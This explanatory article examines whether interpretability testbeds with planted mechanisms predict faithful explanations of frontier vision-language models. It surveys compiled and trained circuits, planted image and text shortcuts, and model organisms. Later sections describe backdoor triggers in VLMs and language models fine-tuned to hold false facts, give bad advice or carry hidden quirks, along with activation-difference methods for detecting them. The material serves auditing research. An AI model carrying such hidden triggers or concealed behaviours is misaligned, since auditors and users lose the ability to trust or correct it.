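# Do interpretability testbeds with planted mechanisms predict faithful explanations of frontier vision-language models?

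## What a testbed with known mechanisms can show about a larger model

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It includes the study of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a large VLM, because training sets its billions of numerical weights and no engineer chooses what they compute. A researcher who explains one of the model's answers therefore has no known mechanism to check the explanation against.

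Researchers work around this by building or training a known rule, cue or circuit into a model, usually a small one. They then run an interpretability method on the model and score how well the output matches what they planted. A set of such models and inputs is a testbed, and the planted mechanism is its ground truth. The score directly measures only how the method performs on the testbed, but most people want to use it as evidence about ordinary models, which have no planted mechanisms, and especially about frontier VLMs, the most capable multimodal models of their time. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most frontier VLMs, so they usually cannot run the method on those models to see how well it works.

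### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs that generate text have three parts, which *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a vision encoder, a bridge module and a large language model. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a kitchen and asks what colour the kettle is. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The bridge module, or projector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Some projectors are a few simple layers that keep one vector per patch, while others condense the patches into a smaller set. The projector's output vectors are called visual tokens.

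The language model processes the visual tokens and the question's word tokens as one sequence. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "red" has the highest probability.

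Different mechanisms could have produced that "red". The vision encoder may have encoded the colour in the kettle's patches, and attention may have carried it to the last position. Or the language model may have predicted "red" from the wording of the question and barely used the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of Google's open model Gemma3-4B, states that how VLMs bind visual features to tokens remains largely unknown.

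### The methods

Input attribution scores each image patch and each word by its contribution to the output. Many versions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. The scores are usually shown as a heat map over the image.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a picture with a red kettle and on a matching picture with a blue one, then copies a single internal activation from the blue run into the red run. If the answer changes to "blue", that activation matters for the colour. Circuit discovery extends this to many components, by repeated patching or by gradient approximations to it, and returns a circuit, which is the subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour.

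Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer in circuit tracing.

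A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, here the kettle's colour, from an activation. Probes take little compute to train, but it is easy to read too much into their results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to decide where to look.

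Researchers developed most of these tools on text-only language models or image classifiers, and much of the evidence that the tools work comes from those models. Lin and colleagues found that the language-model methods carry over to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, but in early 2025 they still listed extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* presents what it calls the first successful framework for doing this.

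### Recovery, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about text models, call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. People can make the same mistake with VLMs, since a heat map centred on the kettle looks right whether or not the model used those patches. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

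On ordinary models researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, sets out four tests for a group of components that supposedly produces a behaviour:

- Necessity: disabling the group should damage the behaviour more than disabling a random group of the same size.
- Sufficiency: the behaviour should survive when reference activations replace everything outside the group.
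- Interchange: swapping the group's activations between inputs should change the output to match.
- Specificity: other behaviours should stay roughly as they were.

These are good tests, but an explanation can do well on some of them and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, notes that a patch can act through dormant or parallel pathways, so a measurable effect does not show that the model normally works that way. Faithfulness scores also depend on the method of intervention. The best-studied circuit in the text-only model GPT-2 small, which picks out the right name in sentences that mention two people, has a headline faithfulness of 87%. According to *Case Studies*, a web page that grades published claims of this kind, that figure comes from mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages, and other procedures bring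 it below 50%.

Recovery, which measures how well a method's output matches a planted mechanism, avoids much of this trouble. A circuit-discovery method gains credit for each connection it reports that belongs to the planted circuit and loses credit for each one that does not. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection also does not apply to a testbed, because its builders know the correct answer.

In arguing for ground-truth benchmarks, Sharkey and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have often failed to validate their hypotheses adequately because validation takes so much time and labour, and that one common check on a description is merely a second description from another method. A model with a known mechanism offers a firmer check. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program directly into a network's weights, and *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues,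 2024) trains networks to follow chosen circuits. Both use small transformers without vision. Lindner and colleagues liken interpretability without models whose mechanisms are known to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

Sharkey and colleagues also warn that if interpretability researchers study only toy models, or a few hand-picked subtasks of larger ones, they may develop methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. This is a concern about external validity, the degree to which a result on a testbed holds for models and inputs outside it.

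### The absolute claim and the ranking claim

People use testbed scores to support two claims about frontier VLMs. The absolute claim is that a method that recovers planted mechanisms also explains a frontier VLM faithfully. The ranking claim is that the method that does better on the testbed also does better on the frontier VLM. An auditor deciding whether to believe an explanation needs the absolute claim to hold, but the ranking claim is enough for a researcher with the budget to try only one method.

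Either can hold without the other. The scores below are invented, and an explanation needs at least 0.80 to be good enough to rely on.

| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the testbed | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness on VLM X | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness on VLM Y | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On VLM X, the ranking claim holds because A still beats B, but the absolute claim fails because A looked excellent on the testbed and its explanations of X are unusable. On VLM Y, the absolute claim holds because A meets the required standard on both the testbed and Y. The ranking claim fails because B beats A on Y, so a researcher who chose A for its testbed results chose the worse method for Y.

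The absolute claim has an additional problem because the rows of the table measure different things, so 0.90 on recovery need not correspond to 0.90 on faithfulness. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what we can infer from benchmark scores, argues more generally that a new metric typically shifts scores beyond any reasonable tolerance, so we can often require only something weaker, such as a stable ranking.

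Freiesleben and Zezulka also present evidence that rankings carry over to new images and tasks better than scores do, though it concerns the accuracy of image classifiers and not interpretability methods. The evidence comes from ImageNet, for years the dominant benchmark in image classification. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, well-known classifiers did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. In a separate comparison, 16 classifiers trained on ImageNet kept almost exactly the same order on other classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better much more securely than claims about how often a classifier will be wrong.

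This somewhat supports the ranking claim, but the analogy is loose. The classifiers did much the same job before and after the move. Interpretability methods rest on different assumptions about the network under study, and changing the network can break one assumption without affecting the others. For example, gradient-based attribution requires informative gradients, and an SAE requires a dictionary that contains the relevant concept. The ranking of interpretability methods can therefore probably change more than the ranking of classifiers.

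### Whether failure counts for more than success

A common reply is that testbeds are useful because they can rule methods out. Lindner and colleagues ask readers to treat results on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues go further, saying that methods which cannot find the circuits in their small transformers "will not give faithful results" in state-of-the-art language models.

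In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to a larger text-only model. They trained hidden decision rules into 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. An agent built from language models then predicted each copy's decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. On copies that had not been trained to explain themselves, the agent reached 75.0% accuracy with the examples alone. The best gradient-based attribution method raised this to 79.7%, but accuracy was 74.9% with an SAE method and 73.3% with circuit tracing. Zhong and colleagues treat the failures as a lower bound on the difficulty of auditing real models, and they caution that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on harder tasks.

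This reasoning is sound when the testbed is easy, as another example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 methods would explain a frontier VLM faithfully, and 285 of them pass the testbed, along with 420 of the other 700. Before the test, a method had a 30% chance of being faithful. Passing raises that only to 40% (285 of 705), while failing lowers it to 5% (15 of 295), so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

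Now suppose the planted network has some oddity, absent from ordinarily trained networks, that causes a third of the methods that would otherwise have passed to fail. Then 190 good and 280 poor methods pass, so a method that passes still has a 40% chance of being good. But the failures now include 110 good methods among 530, so a method that fails has a 21% chance of being good. The asymmetry between passing and failing almost disappears. The argument requires a testbed that is easier *for the method*, and a small, tidy network is not necessarily easier.

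A method may fail on a testbed because the testbed is unusual. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in Tracr's compiled models are zero, unlike anything gradient descent produces. On their own models, two gradient-based methods did worse than one that intervenes directly. The gradients were very small, possibly because of how the models were trained, but another gradient-based method did well, so small gradients cannot fully explain the result. Pando may have a similar problem, because it used existing SAE dictionaries built for Gemma 2, not for the altered copies, and these may have had no entry for a rule added later. A failure deserves the weight that Gupta and colleagues give it once someone has shown that the same method works on an ordinarily trained network of similar size and task.

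All of that evidence comes from models that don't process images. Circuit studies of VLMs have begun to test whether their findings hold outside controlled settings. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits on generated scenes of shapes in a 4 × 4 grid, then checks them on four other datasets, some with natural photographs. Such checks matter because assumptions that look valid in controlled settings can fail silently elsewhere, as *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues in a post-mortem on failed attempts to explain transformer models. For a frontier VLM, these failures are most likely to come from differences in the training recipe that produced the mechanism, the scale of the model, the distribution of processing across image and text, or the statistics of the images.

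## How mechanisms are planted and what is then known

Researchers who plant a mechanism can know up to three things about the model: the deciding cue (the part of the input that determines the answer), the function (the rule that turns the cue into the answer), and the internal location (the attention heads, MLPs or directions in activation space that carry out the rule). If somebody had planted the answer about the kettle, the cue would be the kettle's patches, the function would be to name their colour, and the location would be the components that move the colour from those patches to the last position.

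A heat map is meant to show which cue the model uses, so anyone who knows the cue can grade it. Knowing the cue and the function isn't enough to grade a claim about where in the model a circuit is, because many different circuits can compute the same function from the same cue.

### Programs compiled into weights

Compiling a program into a network gives the most complete knowledge of its mechanism. Lindner and colleagues write their programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select which positions to read and average the values there, as an attention head does. Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position, so the input "xacx" gives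 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The Tracr compiler uses no training. It builds a graph of the program's operations, lists the values each operation can produce, and replaces each operation with a ready-made MLP or attention block. It then places the blocks in layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets directions that no other variable uses in the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

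In the example's compiled network, the vector at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP computes the mark, the attention layer after it computes the fraction, and the other two layers do nothing. A researcher therefore knows the cue, the function and the location, down to a single coordinate. The main imprecision is in numerical functions, which Tracr's MLPs approximate with straight-line segments.

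This certainty depends on features being stored separately, which is rare in trained networks. They often store more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap, an effect called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to reproduce this by compressing a compiled network's vectors into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression matrix, penalizing departures from the original computation. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. But Gupta and colleagues object that compression doesn't change the network's structure, so components that were entirely zero before are still there afterwards.

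### Training a network to match a chosen circuit

Another approach is to choose the circuit in advance and let gradient descent find weights that implement it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this called interchange intervention training (IIT). IIT starts with a causal model, a small diagram of variables and the rules connecting them, and assigns each variable to a part of the network.

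Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researchers run the diagram on the base but give one variable the value it has on the source. They then run the network on the base, replacing the activations assigned to that variable with those from the source. The loss is the difference between the diagram's output and the network's. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, swapping the variable's value has the same effect in the network as in the diagram.

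Their smallest example shows that a network can answer every input correctly without using the intended mechanism. The network should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It computes two hidden numbers, which are supposed to represent the first and second input, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. Before training, it already answers all four possible inputs correctly. The problem appears when it runs on (false, true) with the first hidden number replaced by its value from (true, false). Both hidden numbers now represent true inputs, so the output should be "true", but they are 0.45 and 0.50, which sum to only 0.95. Each hidden number also depends slightly on the other input, and without that contribution the sum doesn't reach the threshold. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way. A single IIT update corrected all six and left the four ordinary answers unchanged.

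IIT tests only the parts of the network that correspond to something in the diagram. Gupta and colleagues point out that the remaining parts can still do some of the work. If a network with three components learns to compute 3x + 2 and only one component belongs to the planned circuit, the other two may still contribute to the answer. The supposed ground truth would then be wrong, and a circuit-discovery method that correctly reported those components would lose credit. Their stricter version, SIIT, has three loss terms:

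- The interchange loss is the one from IIT. It penalises the network when a swap inside the circuit has a different effect than in the diagram.
- The strictness loss covers components outside the circuit. It penalises the network when swapping in their activations from the source moves the output away from the correct answer for the base.
- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

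The InterpBench testbed contains 86 transformers trained in this way. Most follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that picks out the right name. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they behaved correctly in every test swap, both inside and outside the circuit. They then measured how often swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output. The highest rate was 9%, and the rate rounds to zero in 12 of the 16 models. Under plain IIT, many components outside the circuit had large effects.

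SIIT's weights look more natural than Tracr's because the losses specify only what the components must do. Gradient descent can spread the computation over all the weights, and nothing reserves a separate direction for each variable. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for Tracr's. They also ran the circuit-discovery method ACDC and removed the components it rejected at various thresholds. Across five tasks, the resulting changes in accuracy correlated with those of ordinarily trained networks at 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

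This is good evidence that SIIT networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but the "natural" networks in the comparison were small transformers trained on the same single task. SIIT networks look less realistic when compared with GPT-2 small. In InterpBench's name-picking network, swapping the median component of the circuit changed the output 99% of the time, while the average for the circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 small was 2.8%. The two figures are not fully comparable, since each part of InterpBench's simplified circuit occupies a whole layer, but Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy.

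Training also makes the ground truth less certain than in a compiled program. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, some components outside the circuit strongly affected the output. In the network that compares the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output in 75% of cases. The strictness loss allows this because a component outside the circuit can add a constant to the output, which remains when activations are swapped between inputs but disappears when they are set to zero. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

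The planted circuits also gave mixed results on the sufficiency test. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the "x" task, accuracy was zero when an error of 0.05 counted as wrong, but 84% with a tolerance of 0.25. Replacing so many activations at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Someone who didn't know how that network was built could have rejected the planted circuit as unfaithful. Even on a testbed, then, a method can recover the planted circuit and still score poorly on faithfulness.

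InterpBench's ground truth is also limited to whole attention heads and MLPs. A head can act through its attention pattern, the information it copies, or both, and SIIT does not determine which. Swapping one component outside the circuit at a time can also miss backups that become active only when another component fails. For 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues addressed this by intervening on a random half of the components outside the circuit together. They did not score SAEs on InterpBench because each network performs a single task and has too few features for the results to mean much.

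### Letting a cue in the images decide the label

Planting through training data is easier. Researchers choose a rule, label images by it and train a network until it follows the rule. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) used this approach to test input attribution on image classifiers. Its testbed, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each may contain a letter, a large box and a small box, at random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 types of image.

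The label rules range from simple to conditional. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under one conditional rule, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise. Kim and colleagues check accuracy separately on new images of each type. Since some types differ by a single object, they can see whether adding or removing that object changes the prediction. A network that is accurate on every type follows the intended rule on these images, whatever its internal workings.

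The rule determines which objects a heat map should highlight and which it should avoid. Under the conditional rule, the heat map for an image with both boxes and a letter should highlight the boxes and not the letter. Ten leading methods did reasonably well on average when one object decided the label, though all of them failed in some cases. When the label depended on several objects, no method reached an overlap of 0.5 with the correct region. Overlap is the area shared by the highlight and the correct region, divided by the total area they cover together.

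The rule does not fully determine the correct heat map. When a missing object decides the label, it has no pixels to highlight, so SMERF assigns no region to focus on. The rule also does not determine which part of an object the network uses. If a network distinguished the large box from the small one by the length of a single edge, an accurate heat map would show only that edge and would overlap poorly with the whole box. SMERF is therefore best at catching methods that highlight the wrong object.

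### Image, text or both

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to models that process images and text. Their Synthetic Multimodal MNIST pairs a coloured handwritten digit with a text record that contains a number. They choose the digit and the number independently, so neither gives any information about the other. One classifier must predict the digit, another must predict the number, and a third, balanced classifier must predict both.

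The images are simple, but the model is fairly large. Each classifier combines the pretrained VLM Gemma-3-4B-IT with a two-layer MLP trained on the VLM's vector at the last position. Test accuracy was 95.4% for the digit, 100% for the number and 95.0% for both. Because the number does not help identify the digit, a classifier that identifies new digits accurately must be using the image.

Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts. In one version of the digit task, a small mark in the corner of the image indicates the digit 0. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal radiology studies, using 2,182 real studies with X-rays and written reports from the OpenI collection. They added a hospital marker to 6% of the X-rays as a sign of abnormality. Planting a cue did not guarantee that the classifier used it. When the other evidence contradicted the cue, predictions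 followed the corner mark 83% of the time and the hospital marker 97%. They scored explanations only on inputs where the prediction had followed the cue.

The table gives the share of inputs for which each method correctly identified the deciding modality (image or text), and how well its highlighted region overlapped with the planted marks.

| Method | Correct, digit classifier | Correct, number classifier | Overlap, corner mark | Overlap, X-ray marker |
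|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100.0% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| InterSHAP | 100.0% | 100.0% | – | – |
| CMA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

CMA, Hasić and colleagues' own method, searches for an edited image and an edited text that together change the prediction, then scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The image's contribution is the gain from restoring the original image while the text stays edited. The text's contribution is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped, and whatever remains is the interaction. CMA needs only the probabilities of the possible answers, so it can run on models whose weights are secret.

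The first two columns show how much a ranking can depend on the planted cue. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, scores very well on the digit classifier. But it gave most of the credit to the image in both classifiers (84% and 77%), so its success on the first is largely due to a bias towards images. MM-SHAP leaned towards text in both. Of the five methods with imperfect scores, the two best on the digit classifier are the two worst on the number classifier. If only image cues had been planted, KernelSHAP would have almost tied with the two perfect methods, although it is wrong for 60% of inputs when the text determines the output.

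The marker results are more encouraging for the ranking claim. The six methods stayed in the same order on the X-ray marker as on the corner mark, although every method that located the corner mark at all did worse on the X-ray marker, and MultiViz fell from 0.56 to 0.15. Likewise, ImageNet classifiers lost accuracy on new images but kept their ranking. The marker evidence is thin, however, because Hasić and colleagues began with only 10 X-ray cases per group and four of the methods scored between 0.07 and 0.15. Both tests also use planted marks and the same underlying VLM. They suggest that a ranking can hold when the images and task change, but they don't show whether it would hold for a model with no planted cue.

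Hasić and colleagues tried CMA on such a model, the commercial Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, with 47 dermatology cases. The text's average share of the attribution rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. The increase is plausible, since longer descriptions give the model more to use, but nobody knows the correct shares.

In the digit classifier, the digit determines the answer, but planting the mechanism through data leaves unknown how that information travels through Gemma. Attention could move the digit's identity straight from the visual tokens to the last position, or it could move it first to a word in the record, from which a later layer could pass it on. Both routes would produce the same answers, so neither the labels nor the accuracy would show which one Gemma uses.

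The choice between image and text may not happen inside Gemma. Hasić and colleagues describe training only the small MLP on top, and the balanced classifier can read both the digit and the number from Gemma's final vector. If Gemma's weights stayed fixed, the three classifiers differ only in what that MLP uses from the vector. A method that answers "image" for the digit classifier is correct, but one that returns 20 of Gemma's attention heads can't be scored, because nobody planted those heads or knows which ones belong in the answer.

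### Small multimodal transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can control more by training the whole network themselves on synthetic data. Huang, Roth and colleagues did this in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains eight examples, each with one vector from each of two modalities and a label. The model must then label a new pair of vectors. At least one example belongs to the same class as the new pair, so the right label is always in the prompt.

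The vectors stand in for words and images and are random points clustered around a centre for each class. Huang and colleagues first trained the two-layer transformers on one modality and then attached the other through a projector, much as developers attach a vision encoder to a trained language model.

Here the data fix the correct answer but not the strategy. A model can copy the label from the matching example or memorise which classes go with which labels. To find out which strategy the trained models used, Huang and colleagues had to test them on new classes and on prompts with swapped labels. With a single modality, larger models needed more varied data before they copied instead of memorising.

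They also had to discover the circuit. They measured attention patterns and found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head, called an induction head, that attends from the new item to the label of the matching example. Disabling the previous-token head reduced accuracy from 0.970 to 0.199, and disabling the induction head reduced it to 0.062. Both heads are clearly necessary, but they were found with interpretability methods, and the circuit may include other components. Scoring a new method against this circuit would measure its agreement with earlier methods, which is the kind of check that Sharkey and colleagues complain about.

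The testbed is more useful for predicting what an ordinary VLM contains. Huang and colleagues looked for the same two types of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM, and found that it had largely inherited them from its text-only language model. They then disabled the five strongest heads of each type on 50 questions where guessing would score 0.50. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.65 without the previous-token heads and to 0.58 without the induction heads. The induction heads had also mattered more in the small network, so it correctly predicted which type would matter more in the large one. Huang and colleagues call the link "a qualitative bridge" and do not claim to have fully verified it.

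### Known triggers in pretrained VLMs

A trigger is a chosen cue that makes a model produce an output its trainer selected. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) studies hidden triggers as a security threat, including in VLMs that caption images and answer questions about them. The trainer knows the cue and can test its effect by adding it to an input or removing it and seeing whether the output changes. An attribution method should then point to the trigger on the inputs where it takes effect. The corner mark and the hospital marker are similar but harmless cues, though they determine a classifier's label rather than generated text.

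This approach can be used with large models that handle ordinary images, but the trainer knows very little about the rest of the model. There is no ground truth for inputs without the trigger, and even when the trigger is present, the trainer doesn't know how it produces its effect inside the model. Lyu found that trigger tokens in text-only models pull attention away from other words, but observed this in models that already had triggers. The same limit applies to many model organisms, which are models trained to show a chosen behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it.

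### Circuits in vision-language models

None of these testbeds plants a known internal circuit in a VLM. The nearest precedent is a network that Geiger and colleagues trained with IIT to carry out written commands in a grid world. It combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one and outputs actions, so it lacks the visual tokens and the large language model that make VLMs hard to explain. Researchers can use these testbeds to grade input attributions on a real VLM, but can grade circuits only on other kinds of network, mostly small transformers that read text.

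| How the mechanism is planted | What is known afterwards | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program (Lindner and colleagues) | Cue, function and exact location | Transformers with a few layers | None |
| IIT (Geiger and colleagues) | Function and location of the assigned parts; other parts may contribute | An image classifier, a pretrained text model and a grid-world network | Handwritten digits; a grid world |
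| SIIT (Gupta and colleagues) | Cue, function and location, down to heads and MLPs | Very small transformers; 6 layers for the name-picking network | None |
| Labels that follow a rule (Kim and colleagues) | Cue and function on the tested types of image | Convolutional image classifiers | Generated letters and boxes |
| Labels that depend on image, text or both (Hasić and colleagues) | Deciding modality; position of planted marks | Gemma-3-4B-IT with a small MLP on top | Handwritten digits; real X-rays with an added marker |
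| Synthetic multimodal prompts (Huang and colleagues) | Correct answer; researchers infer the strategy and circuit afterwards | Two-layer transformers | Mostly random vectors in place of images |
| Trigger training (Lyu) | Trigger and its effect on the output | Pretrained VLMs | Images for captioning and question answering |

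## How the training recipe changes what methods find

Most of the larger testbeds, including the 720 models in Pando and the VLMs with hidden triggers, plant their mechanism by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. The extra data are usually narrow, meaning that nearly every example concerns the new behaviour. An ordinary VLM that tended to call kettles red would instead have learned to do so from millions of images and texts, hardly any of them about kettles. If narrow fine-tuning makes a behaviour unusually easy to find, a method can do well on the testbed and still be of little use on an ordinary model.

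### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how large this effect can be in text-only models. They examined 33 model organisms from four families, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine and investing. Another six played a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

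The researchers run both the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences over all the samples. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on relevant inputs, these averages would contain little information about the planted behaviour.

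The averages contained a great deal of information about the fine-tuning data. Patchscope reads an average by inserting the vector into a prompt in which each word is repeated, so that the model's next word shows what the vector represents. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the organism and model. Steering instead adds the vector to the model's activations while it generates text. When a model fine-tuned to prefer cats was prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer was about cats.

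An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no readings. On specific details, its answers earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of organisms with the readings and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues found no such clear trace of ordinary fine-tuning when they compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training. They also compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with these earlier versions, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that a small amount of narrow training at the end can obscure the effects of the other training.

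This trace mostly reflects the subject of the fine-tuning data and is present even when the model reads about something else, so it doesn't explain how the model reached any particular answer. A method that reads "Culinary" off the activations deserves credit for recovering roughly what was planted, but it doesn't show which components carry out the behaviour. The other two studies in this section also score whether an investigator can name the planted behaviour, and neither grades a circuit.

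### Overfitting as an explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always representing "cakes", even without evidence that the text is about cakes.

To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect on the loss. They split each activation of the fine-tuned model into a part that lies along the average difference and a part that doesn't. They then replaced the first part with the original model's and left the second alone:

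h′ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned)

Here P is the projection onto the direction of the average difference, and I is the identity. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on general text. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. The loss on general text fell in the Qwen and Llama models and rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. Replacing other directions in Gemma also raised it, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations so much that any replacement did some damage.

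This explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added general web text. Even one general sample for every ten documents shrank the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5.

However, the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in the Llama model, where the trace fell to the baseline at the smallest dose. A weakly learned behaviour is harder to find in any model, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from more realistic training and how much from less successful training.

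### The same quirk at the same strength

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by holding the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They trained 61 text-only models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to each have one of three harmless quirks. The quirks were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and bringing up submarines when the subject is military. The researchers used four types of training, three of them both with and without unrelated data, for a total of seven recipes.

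| Type of training | What the model learns from | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations that show the quirk | None, or an equal amount |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, advertisements and other texts with the quirk woven in | None, or an equal amount |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to each prompt, of which the preferred one shows the quirk | None, or an equal amount |
| Integrated preference training | The preference data from OLMo's own development, with the quirk added | The rest of those data |

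Integrated training is the most realistic of these. OLMo's developers published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the preference stage with quirk examples making up less than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs. The result approximates the model OLMo's developers would have produced if the quirk had been in their data.

The quirk expression rate is the share of answers that show the quirk when the prompt is about the relevant subject. Suppose a method finds a quirk in 90% of attempts on one model and 40% on another. If the first model shows the quirk in 80% of relevant answers and the second in 20%, the difference in the method's success may have nothing to do with the training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models expressed each quirk at similar rates. Nearly all the models in the main comparison ended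 up within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's rate. The typical rate was about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines.

They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on other subjects and that a language model couldn't guess them from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. The OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents failed the second check. The researchers left them out of the main results, along with the matching Gemma models.

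They then applied four methods to the activation differences: an activation oracle, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activation vectors in plain words. A second language model, which doesn't know the quirk, guesses it from the descriptions. The logit lens converts an activation into words by applying the model's output layer to it early, and the Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for changes in representation between layers. They also tried SAEs on the Gemma models, but only one of 12 models scored above the noise on unrelated prompts.

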